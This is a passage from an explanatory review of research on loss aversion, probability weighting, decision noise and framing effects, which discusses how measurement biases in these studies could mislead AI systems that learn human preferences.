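Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) used such a list in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, which defended loss aversion with data from 17,720 people in five samples. The first sample was 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a car. They decided whether to accept each of a series of coin tosses, in which they could win €6 or lose an amount that rose from €2 to €7 over the series. Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing €6 by the smallest loss that a buyer refused, so someone who would risk €2 but not €3 had a λ of 2.

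The other samples consisted of American households and included more than 3,000 millionaires, for whom a few dollars would matter little. The average λ was above 1 in every sample, and Zeif and Yechiam note that it exceeded 2.25 in most of the studies.

But the losses on the list bias λ upward, because four of the six are smaller than the gain and only one is larger. People who pay no attention and start refusing at a random point on the list will have an average λ of about 1.6. If the losses were €4, €5, €6, €7 and €8, their average would be 1.06.

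Attentive people may be affected too. In four experiments, Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses that people saw, and found loss aversion, no loss aversion or its reverse, depending on the range. They suggest that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have seen. If gains run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, a $15 loss is among the largest losses, while a $15 gain looks mediocre. Experiments often have this imbalance. *Revise the Belief in Loss Aversion* notes that brain-imaging studies of loss aversion often offer gains about twice the size of the losses. This design is convenient if λ is about 2, but it may also push estimates of λ towards 2.

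The order of the bets and the wording of the options can also affect how loss averse people appear. When losses rise steadily down a list, some people may assume they should pick only one bet, as in a multiple-choice exam, and accept only the best. If the options are "accept" and "reject", rejecting leaves things as they are, so people who dislike change or don't want to make an effort will look loss averse.

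Zeif and Yechiam tested these explanations. They first gave Mrkva and colleagues' lists to 400 people online and got much the same result. Only 23% accepted the even bet on $6, and the average λ for the small lotteries was 1.46. The average was 1.59 among people who saw the losses in rising order and 1.32 among those who saw the same bets shuffled. They then ran five more studies with 2,001 people, in which they balanced losses smaller than the gain with larger ones and presented the bets in random order. The table gives the share of people who accepted a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same amount.

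| Amount won or lost | Original lists | Balanced lists in random order |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 23% | 51–52% |
| $10 | – | 64% |
| $20 | – | 50% |
| $40 | – | 35% |
| $100 | 7% | 27–34% |

With balanced lists, people were as willing to take the $6 and $20 bets as to refuse them, and they somewhat favored the $10 bet. Most refused to risk $40 or $100, and λ was about 1.5 for stakes averaging $100. The wording had a smaller effect. In the $6 lotteries, λ averaged 1.00 when people could accept or reject a bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and "get 0".

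People were not choosing at random when the stakes were small, as they might if they didn't think hard about $6. In the noisy-rational model, bets with small stakes differ little in value, so choices between them should be close to random even if λ is well above 1. A λ of 1.5 and enough noise to produce 33% acceptance at $100 would produce 49% at $6. But in a study with real payments, 69% accepted a bet to win or lose $6, and only 44% accepted when the loss rose to $7. Noise also cannot explain why 64% accepted the $10 bet, because a λ above 1 keeps acceptance below half.

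The balanced lists also have weaknesses. The smallest loss in the $6 lotteries was $4, so no one's calculated λ could exceed 1.5, and the averages may understate how much the most cautious people dislike losses. The acceptance rates don't have this problem. In the study with real payments, the experimenters gave people $8 at the start and took any losses out of it, and people may gamble more freely with money they have just received.

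FORRT records Zeif and Yechiam's work as a mixed replication, which seems right because they reproduced the original result, but most of it disappeared when they changed the list. Other evidence suggests that some loss aversion remains. *The attention–aversion gap* (Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues) reports small but reliable loss aversion in large and varied sets of choices. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) cites an experiment in which most people refused an even bet on $50, which fits the refusals at $40 and $100. The case for loss aversion is weak for stakes of a few dollars.

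### Who is loss averse?

Most experiments on loss aversion used students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of Americans and paid them according to their choices. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, so anyone who accepts it either enjoys risk or gives losses less weight than gains. 60% of the representative sample that was asked this question accepted the bet, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh.

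Chapman and colleagues asked 87 experts, mostly recruited through research networks and social media, to predict these figures. The experts were close for the students, at 31%, but their average guess for the general public was 30%, half the true figure. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

Only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average, so they weren't simply keener on gambling. To separate caution about gambles from attitudes to losses, Chapman and colleagues used a method that chooses each question based on the person's previous answers. They first assumed that λ was probably around 2.3, then revised this by Bayes' rule. Even so, between 47% and 57% of the public, depending on the survey, had an estimated λ below 1, compared with between 16% and 32% of students.

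People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more likely to be loss averse, so it is hard to see loss aversion as a mistake that cleverer people avoid. The least loss-averse people didn't choose optimally either, since many of them took bets that lose money on average.

Earlier surveys may have missed these people because they offered no bets that lose money on average. Chapman and colleagues mention one such study of the general public, which used 56 lotteries and found a median λ of 2.38. They argue that their own result doesn't come from people gambling with the survey's money, because a model that allowed for this fitted the choices poorly. Colin Camerer, one of the economists on the project, also worked on the meta-analysis that put λ at 1.955, so the disagreement isn't simply between two opposing groups of researchers.

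A person's λ is moderately stable. Among those who took the survey twice, about six months apart, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.38, about the same as for risk aversion. Of those with a λ below 1 the first time, 71% were still below 1 the second time. They were also more likely to have gambled recently and had more of their assets in shares. The gambling and shareholdings were self-reported, but these links suggest that the survey's estimates of λ are related to the choices people make outside it.

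Evidence about which people are most loss averse is less consistent. Mrkva and colleagues found more loss aversion among older people and less among those who knew a lot about the product. For example, car buyers who knew about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy, but not about comfort. Zeif and Yechiam found no link with age in their first study and a weak one in part of their second. *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion* (Gupta and Mukherjee, 2025) pooled five datasets with 1,120 people and found that loss aversion was lowest at around age 51.

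### Mugs and the endowment effect

The best-known evidence for loss aversion outside gambles is the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published experiments in which they gave coffee mugs to a random half of the Cornell students taking part and let them sell the mugs to the other half. Because the owners were chosen at random, they should have liked the mugs no more than the other students did, and about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because owners wanted roughly twice what the others would pay.

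Loss aversion explains this. If a mug is worth m to everyone, an owner who sees parting with it as a loss will want λ × m. A buyer who sees the mug as a gain, and does not feel the payment as a loss, will pay m. The ratio of the two prices is then λ. Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ this way when they had car buyers price a small metal model car. But if buyers also feel the payment as a loss, they will pay only m/λ, and the ratio becomes λ². A ratio of 2 would then mean a λ of only about 1.4.

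Other explanations do not require loss aversion. The marketing researcher David Gal suspected that the students were mostly indifferent and kept what they had out of inertia. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) quotes him as saying that "people just didn't really care very much." Sellers and buyers may also each be trying to avoid a bad deal, or they may think first of different things. Mrkva and colleagues favour this last explanation, in which sellers think first about the object's good points and buyers about what else they could do with the money.

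In 2005, the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suggested that people had misunderstood the experiment. Many researchers ask each person for a price and then draw another at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the seller's, she sells at the drawn price. She therefore gains nothing by asking for more than the object is worth to her, and she may lose a good sale. But people used to haggling may ask for too much when selling and offer too little when buying. When Plott and Zeiler explained the procedure carefully and let people practise, the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared.

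Later studies also suggest that the endowment effect and loss aversion in gambles are largely separate. Mrkva and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between them, but when Zeif and Yechiam measured loss aversion with a balanced list, the correlation was 0.17. Their participants wanted 4.28 experimental dollars to sell a lottery ticket and would pay 2.47 to buy one, although the same people had an average λ of 0.91 in the gambles. The ticket gave a 1% chance of 20 experimental dollars, so even the buying price was more than twelve times its average value of 0.20. Either the small chance of a prize appealed to them strongly or, as Plott and Zeiler might have suspected, many of them had not understood what they were pricing. Chapman and colleagues also found an endowment effect in most of their participants, but it did not correlate with any of their measures of loss aversion.

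An AI system that learns from a person's buying and selling still has to allow for the gap, but it shouldn't use its size to predict how she will feel about losing a bet.

### Flats, golf and bonuses

Field studies avoid the problem of confusing experiments, because professionals and home owners usually understand what they are doing. Mrkva and colleagues cite a well-known 2001 study of flat sellers by David Genesove and Christopher Mayer. Owners who stood to sell at a loss asked for more than owners of similar flats who had paid less. Inertia does not easily explain this, since both groups owned a flat and were trying to sell it. But a seller who paid a high price may have paid for something the records omit, such as a pleasant view, and may reasonably want that money back.

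Golf offers a cleaner comparison. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need, but only the total over all the holes decides the tournament. A putt to finish one stroke under par is therefore worth as much as a putt to avoid finishing one over. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer nevertheless found in 2011 that professionals, including Tiger Woods, made putts for par about two percentage points more often than similar putts to go under it. A player putting for par may have learned something from an earlier putt on the same green, but the researchers tried to allow for this. The result is good evidence that experts treat par as a reference point even when a lot of money is at stake. It doesn't provide a λ for use elsewhere, because nobody knows how much extra effort or attention produces a difference of two percentage points.

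Experience has no consistent effect on loss aversion. In studies that Mrkva and colleagues cite, experienced sports memorabilia dealers were less loss averse than beginners, but experienced traders in shares and options were more loss averse.

Some employers have tried to use loss aversion by describing a bonus as money workers already have and could lose. The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion* describes a factory where this raised teams' productivity by about 1% more than the same bonus described as a gain. In a school experiment, teachers received a bonus in advance and had to return it if their pupils did badly. This worked in the first year but not in the second, and the earlier payment may have mattered as much as the threat of losing the money. The 1% effect is much smaller than a λ of 2 might suggest, although a worker who cares twice as much about a bonus will not necessarily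 work twice as hard.

### What the wrong λ does to a learner

Suppose a system is estimating how much a free evening is worth to someone, and the true value is $100. It observes her choices on even bets in which she could gain an evening or lose money, and on others in which she could lose an evening or gain money. If her λ is 2, she will risk at most $50 to gain an evening, but she will risk losing one only for a chance to gain at least $200. If the system assumes her λ is 1, it will estimate that an evening is worth $50 to her from the first kind of bet and $200 from the second.

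A learner that assumes a λ of 2 about someone whose true λ is 1 makes the opposite mistakes:

| True λ | Assumed λ | Inferred value when she could gain an evening | Inferred value when she could lose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $50 | $200 |
| 1 | 2 | $200 | $50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | $67 | $150 |
| 1.5 | 2 | $133 | $75 |

Neither more data of the same kind nor a different β will correct these errors, and the same is true of the annotators' constant pull towards one answer. A learner with data on both kinds of bet, however, can detect that its two estimates conflict and solve for λ. In the first row, the estimates differ by a factor of four, which is λ². But an assistant that only suggests additions to a person's schedule or shopping basket might never observe her giving anything up, so it would have no second estimate to compare.

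Loss aversion over money probably matters little in the most familiar form of RLHF, because an annotator who compares two chatbot answers stands to lose nothing. Loss aversion could matter more when one option takes something away, for example when an editing assistant deletes a paragraph the user wrote, but experiments on coin tosses cannot show how much. Some language model training methods build prospect theory's value function into the training objective, and their developers have to choose a λ or its equivalent.

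The disputed estimates can also influence AI systems through text. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses and then offered it a list of bets. Its average λ was 1.79 after Brown and colleagues' abstract and 1.04 after Yechiam and Zeif's, compared with 1.09 with no abstract. The instructions told the model to use only the information provided, so it unsurprisingly followed the abstract. But anyone who uses a language model to simulate human choices may get results that depend on which side of this debate the model has been exposed to.

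The moderate stability that Chapman and colleagues found suggests that it would be worthwhile for a learner to estimate λ for each person instead of assuming it. An average λ would fit few people well if about half weigh losses less than gains and the other half weigh them more. But an estimate for one person may not apply to their other decisions. A λ of 1.5 from bets on $100 would make an assistant too cautious with that person's $10 decisions if she resembles Zeif and Yechiam's participants. An estimate from a list of rising losses would be too high even for the stakes on the list. The learner would need to vary the stakes, balance the gains and losses, and avoid making refusal the default before relying heavily on any single λ.

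## Gambles with stated and experienced odds: how people weigh probabilities

Most bets used to measure loss aversion are coin tosses, so they show little about how people treat other odds. When the odds vary, people depart from expected utility in a different way, which the economist Maurice Allais demonstrated in 1953 with two choices.

| Choice | Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
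|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Certain million | – | 100% | – |
| First | Gamble | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | Smaller prize | – | 11% | 89% |
| Second | Larger prize | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Each answer seems sensible, but no utility function fits both. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who prefers the certain million must have

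u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), and therefore 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

Someone's preference for the $1 million in the first choice implies that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million. Someone who prefers the larger prize in the second choice must have 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), so $5 million is worth more than 1.1 times as much to her. Nobody's utilities can satisfy both conditions.

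The usual kind of random error doesn't explain the pattern either. The difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both choices, so the noisy-rational model predicts that the same share of people will choose the option with a chance at $5 million each time, whatever the value of β. Some people defend their pair of answers on reflection, perhaps because ending up with nothing after refusing a guaranteed $1 million would hurt more than losing a gamble they were unlikely to win.

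### The weighting curve

Prospect theory explains the Allais choices by replacing probabilities with decision weights. In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman used this formula for the weight of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance, p^γ is 0.060 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.994. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.61, is 1.090, so the weight is 0.060/1.090, or 5.5%, more than five times the probability. For a 99% chance the two terms swap, and the weight is 0.994/1.090, or 91.2%, almost eight percentage points below the probability.

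In the Allais choices, reducing the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by 8.8 points, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the weight by only 0.9. These weights can explain both common answers if a person values $5 million between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. However, the value function from the same 1992 study puts that ratio at 4.1, so it would have to flatten much more at such large sums for the explanation to work. The theory does better with Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, which used prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. For those prizes, the weights fit both answers at any ratio from 1.02 to 1.26, and the value function gives 1.04.

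The curve can also explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. With the 1992 estimates, she values a 1% chance of $100 at about $3.70 and a 99% chance at about $90. The pattern reverses for losses, so she will pay extra to remove a small risk but gamble to escape an almost certain loss. Psychologists call this combination of preferences the fourfold pattern.

Chan and colleagues' simulations partly cover probability weighting, although it isn't among the five departures they list. Their formula for the illusion of control, with n set to 0.61, turns 1% into 5.7% and 99% into 94.3%. A simulated person with n below 1 therefore resembles someone who overweights small chances more than someone who feels in control. However, the formula represents the distortion as a false belief, whereas a person who overweights a 1% chance may know that it is 1%.

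### The 1979 questions in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper, whose samples ranged from 64 to 141 people. They recruited 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, scaled the sums to local household incomes and gave everyone all the questions in random order. The money was hypothetical, as in 1979.

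In 1979, 16 of the 17 questions had produced a clear majority. When Ruggeri and colleagues pooled the countries, 15 of those 16 again had a significant majority on the same side, including both halves of the Allais pair. Most people also still preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, and a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Within single countries, 81% of the results were significant in the original direction. Of the effects, 77% were smaller than in 1979.

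The question that failed to replicate offered a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65% chose the 4,000 gamble, but only 51% did in the replication. This failure is more of a problem than the overall score suggests, because the question is paired with another in which most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four should not change anyone's preference under expected utility theory, but it also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the answers of people who choose with some random error will drift towards 50%. A majority for the 4,000 gamble would have ruled out random error as the explanation, but an even split does not clearly do so. The Allais pair is better evidence for probability weighting because the majority preference does reverse.

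Ruggeri and colleagues also compared people's answers within 13 pairs of questions. Twelve of these comparisons replicated in the pooled data, and ten replicated in every country. The three that did not replicate in every country all concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the answer pairs, and expected utility theory for 44%. However, random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time, because only one of the four possible answer pairs counts against it. A fairer comparison is that 47% of the answer pairs fitted prospect theory alone, against 25% by chance. The most common number of such pairs per person was five out of 13, so the theory describes populations better than individuals.

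None of this settles the dispute over λ, because none of the questions offered a bet that combined a gain with a loss.

### When people learn the odds by sampling

Outside experiments, people seldom know the exact odds. They learn them by trying things. To study this, experimenters show people two unlabelled boxes on a screen and let them draw outcomes from each, free of charge, for as long as they like. People then make one choice that counts. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give these results from an influential 2004 experiment:

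| Risky option | Safe option | Chose risk when told the odds | Chose risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, people who sampled the boxes acted as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than people who read the odds did. In the second row, for example, the rarer outcome is the 20% chance of winning nothing, which put off most people who read the odds but few who sampled.

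Wulff and colleagues then collected the original data from 27 articles and one unpublished replication, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between described and sampled odds averaged 9.7 percentage points, or 13.4 on a second measure based on how often prospect theory predicted the choice. Correcting for publication bias did not change the conclusion. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe but only about 7.5 when both were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options contain rare outcomes, the effects may partly cancel out.

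Much of the gap arises because people draw few samples. When one option was safe, they typically drew 14 times in all. If half of those draws came from the risky box, a person had a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. Across all the problems where people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome 36% of the time. Someone who has never seen the 32 doesn't know it is there, so she isn't underweighting it in any psychological sense.

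People still chose differently from stated and experienced odds in five of six problems even when the frequencies they saw were close to the true odds, so small samples do not fully explain the gap. But it is unclear whether people underweight the rare outcomes they do see. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and the rest were in between or inconclusive. It is therefore safe to say that people choosing from experience underweight rare events relative to the true odds, but not that they do so relative to the frequencies they observed.

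### The same pattern without any risk

People who overweight a stated 1% chance may be unusually fond of long shots, or they may miscalculate what a long shot is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the risk. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, for instance 90 that contained $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would open all 100 and pay the average, which is $22.50 for certain. Any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

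People made much the same mistakes with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, and the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong without risk as with it. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion with mirrors, about 80% as strong as with lotteries. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely errors caused by the difficulty of valuing a complicated object, and that they reveal little about how people feel about risk.

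Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of the participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

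Confusion can produce answers that look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who names random amounts between $0 and $25 will average $12.50 whatever the odds. She will seem to overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and to undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. People who are careless with lotteries will also be careless with mirrors, which could produce the correlation.

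In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of every mirror in the fourfold and loss-aversion tasks still differed significantly from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained about as strong. These are fair points, but a minority of careless answers would move the average in that direction without changing the median.

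Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards 50% instead of towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Their results conflict. In a 2023 follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. In a newer experiment by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors, according to Data Colada. The 1979 questions also offered two options, so careless answering cannot explain the majorities that Ruggeri and colleagues found.

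Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but denies that this counts against probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as well as to bets, and called its consequences "normatively unacceptable". On this view, complexity is one cause of probability weighting rather than a competing explanation. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) similarly attributes the distortion to how the brain encodes probabilities, combined with expectations that adapt to the probabilities a person usually meets. If so, a γ estimated in one setting may not hold in another.

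Oprea and Wakker both treat the probability weights as errors, so a system that chooses on someone's behalf should use the true odds. The case for ignoring the weights is stronger than it was for loss aversion, where the extra weight may reflect real distress. But someone who would be miserable at losing a near-certain prize has a similar claim to have that distress counted.

### Opposite corrections

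Before the system can choose for the user, it has to work out what she values, and how she learned the odds affects what it infers. Suppose an assistant deletes a file the user needs in 1% of sessions, and a learner is estimating how bad a deletion is for her. If the learner states the odds and asks what she would pay to remove the risk, she may treat the 1% as about 4%, the weight that the 1992 estimates give to a 1% chance of a loss. Taking her answer at face value would then make a deletion seem about four times as bad as it is, so the learner should lower its estimate.

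Suppose instead that nobody tells her the odds, and the learner infers her preferences from whether she still uses the assistant after 20 sessions. There is an 82% chance that she has never seen a deletion, in which case she keeps using it and the learner concludes that lost files hardly bother her. Here the estimate needs to go up, but multiplying it by a fixed number won't help, because her behaviour contains no information about an event she doesn't know can happen. The other 18% of users have seen deletions in at least 5% of their sessions and may well overreact. A majority vote among users would miss the problem, but an average of what they would pay might be roughly right.

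Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers mostly avoid this difficulty, because the annotator judges a finished answer and not a gamble. It arises when people judge a plan with uncertain results or a system that rarely fails. A learner using such judgments should record whether people read the odds or learned them from experience and, if from experience, which outcomes they saw. The size of either correction is uncertain. The 4% comes from a curve fitted to choices between monetary gambles, and the gap between described and experienced odds shrinks by more than half when neither option has a certain outcome.

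## Repeated and reworded questions: decision noise, framing and context effects

In most of the experiments on gambles, each person answered each question once. One answer is not enough to tell whether someone prefers an option or just happened to pick it that day, so some experimenters ask again. Others change only the wording or the set of options, to see whether many people's answers shift in the same direction. The noisy-rational model cannot explain such shifts, because it assumes each option has one fixed reward.

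### The same gamble twice

In 1949 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had ten Harvard students and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gamble. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, each player received $1 at the start of a session and then repeatedly decided whether to risk 5 cents on beating a given hand at poker dice.

Under expected utility theory, a player should refuse every prize below some threshold and accept every prize above it. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reproduces one player's results from an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, which show no such threshold. The player accepted more often as the prize rose, reaching 50% when the possible gain was a little over 5.5 cents, against a possible loss of 5 cents. Mosteller and Nogee called this halfway point indifference, an idea they borrowed from psychologists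 who ranked lights by how often people judged one to be brighter than another. One student chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could not draw a utility curve for him.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose one gamble from each of 100 pairs, then repeated all the questions on another occasion. In this and similar experiments, people typically make the same choice both times for 75–85% of questions, according to Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. If all the questions were equally hard, someone whose answers agreed 80% of the time would choose the option she usually prefers 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. In the noisy-rational model, this corresponds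 to β times the reward gap being about 2.1.

The noisy-rational formula's central prediction, that people choose more consistently when the options differ more in value, holds up well. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose from each of 47 pairs of gambles four times. Repeated choices agreed in 80.7% of comparisons, and more often when the expected values of the two gambles were further apart. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes the same pattern in a wide variety of tasks.

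Spicer and colleagues found that answers agreed less the further apart the repetitions were, although the interval should make no difference if rewards and β are fixed. Perhaps people remembered their recent answers, or their way of choosing drifted. People also became more consistent with practice, but their choices came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility, and they relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb. A learner that estimated β from consistency alone would therefore treat their choices as better evidence of what they value, even as they took more shortcuts.

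More seriously, noise may itself produce a bias. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that people sense sums of money imprecisely, much as they sense the number of dots on a screen. Someone with only a vague impression of a sum can estimate it better by adjusting towards the sums she usually sees, but this makes large and small sums seem closer together. Suppose she perceives the ratio of two sums as the true ratio to the power 0.9. If she only wants as much money as possible, an even chance of a prize should be worth half the prize to her. But she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain sum only when the prize is 2^(1/0.9), or about 2.16, times that sum, so she looks risk averse.

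In support of this, Khaw and colleagues found that people whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to small risks, and another team replicated the result. The correlation is not decisive, because people who found the task confusing might also answer erratically and choose safer options. But other experimenters have made people more cautious by giving them something else to keep in mind, which is harder to explain if caution is simply a preference. If Khaw and colleagues are right, averaging over many answers removes the randomness but leaves the caution it caused.

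Even if noise is harmless in itself, a learner can mistake it for a difference in risk attitude. Olschewski and colleagues describe two imaginary people whose utility for a sum x is x^a, where a is 0.8 for the risk-averse person and 1.2 for the risk-seeking one. If β is 0.12 for the first and 0.0188 for the second, both choose the same option 74% of the time in one pair of gambles and 63% of the time in another. A learner could not tell them apart with any realistic amount of data from those two pairs. The remedy is to ask about gambles that risk-averse and risk-seeking people rank in opposite orders. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five models of noise and concluded that the model of noise may matter far more for predicting choices than the theory of utility.

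### Intransitive choices

If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of fixed rewards can describe her preferences. She may also be easy to exploit, because a trader could charge her a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and she would have paid three times to get back what she started with. Moscati traces this "money pump" argument to a 1955 article by the philosophers Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Davidson and Suppes soon found such cycles when they asked seven music students to choose between gambles for classical records. The records were probably too similar for the students to rank them reliably.

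In 1969, Amos Tversky designed a series of gambles to produce intransitive choices. The gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay, and people tended to choose the larger prize. When the same people chose between the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the likelier win. But Tversky had selected his eight participants from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to this pattern. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found significant intransitivity in only one of the eight.

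Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober extended the argument in 2011 by asking whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Suppose someone has three rankings in mind, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and uses each a third of the time. She will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which looks like a cycle although she never holds intransitive preferences. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, which limits the strength of the cycle: the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200%. In their new experiment, which repeated each choice 20 times, the results for nearly everyone were compatible with such a mixture.

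Michael Birnbaum objected that percentages can hide real cycles, because they ignore which answers a person gave together, and that repeated answers are not independent. His point is fair, but the case for widespread intransitivity is still weak. Regenwetter and colleagues' result is still a problem for a learner that uses the noisy-rational formula. Under that formula, a person who chooses A over B and B over C more than half the time must also choose A over C more than half the time, and a mixture of rankings can break that rule. Regenwetter and colleagues defend the idea that people have a transitive ranking at each moment, but not that the ranking stays the same.

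### The same outcomes in different words

Framing is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. The best-known demonstration is a 1981 experiment in which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

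| Wording | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Prospect theory explains the switch by the reflection effect, because "saved" makes the outcomes look like gains and "die" makes them look like losses. With β set to 1, a learner would infer from the first group's answers that the certain programme is better by 0.9, and from the second group's that it is worse by 1.3.

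The effect replicates, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Richard Klein and colleagues' 2014 Many Labs project repeated the disease problem as one of 13 effects tested on 6,344 people in 36 samples. It found an effect of about 0.60 standard deviations, down from 1.13 in the original study. If choices are otherwise evenly split, the smaller effect shifts them by roughly 26 percentage points and the original by 50. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky framing found an average effect of 0.31, and a 2018 reanalysis that corrected for publication bias raised it to 0.52. The size varied considerably with how the experimenters changed the wording.

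Some researchers deny that the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so the certain programme seems better than when it is described as "400 people will die". When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had added "exactly" in a larger test and still found a strong effect. Differences in implied meaning may explain part of the shift, but probably not most of it.

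In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated two experiments from the early 2000s, using 1,920 American participants. In one, people imagined registering in a new state and decided whether to become organ donors. In the original study, 82% agreed when being a donor was the default and 42% when it was not. In the replication, 73.5% and 62.5% agreed. The default still had an effect, but its size on the noisy-rational scale fell from about 1.8 to 0.5. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants that found a strong average effect of defaults. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues note that published effects of such interventions tend to be larger than the ones government units record.

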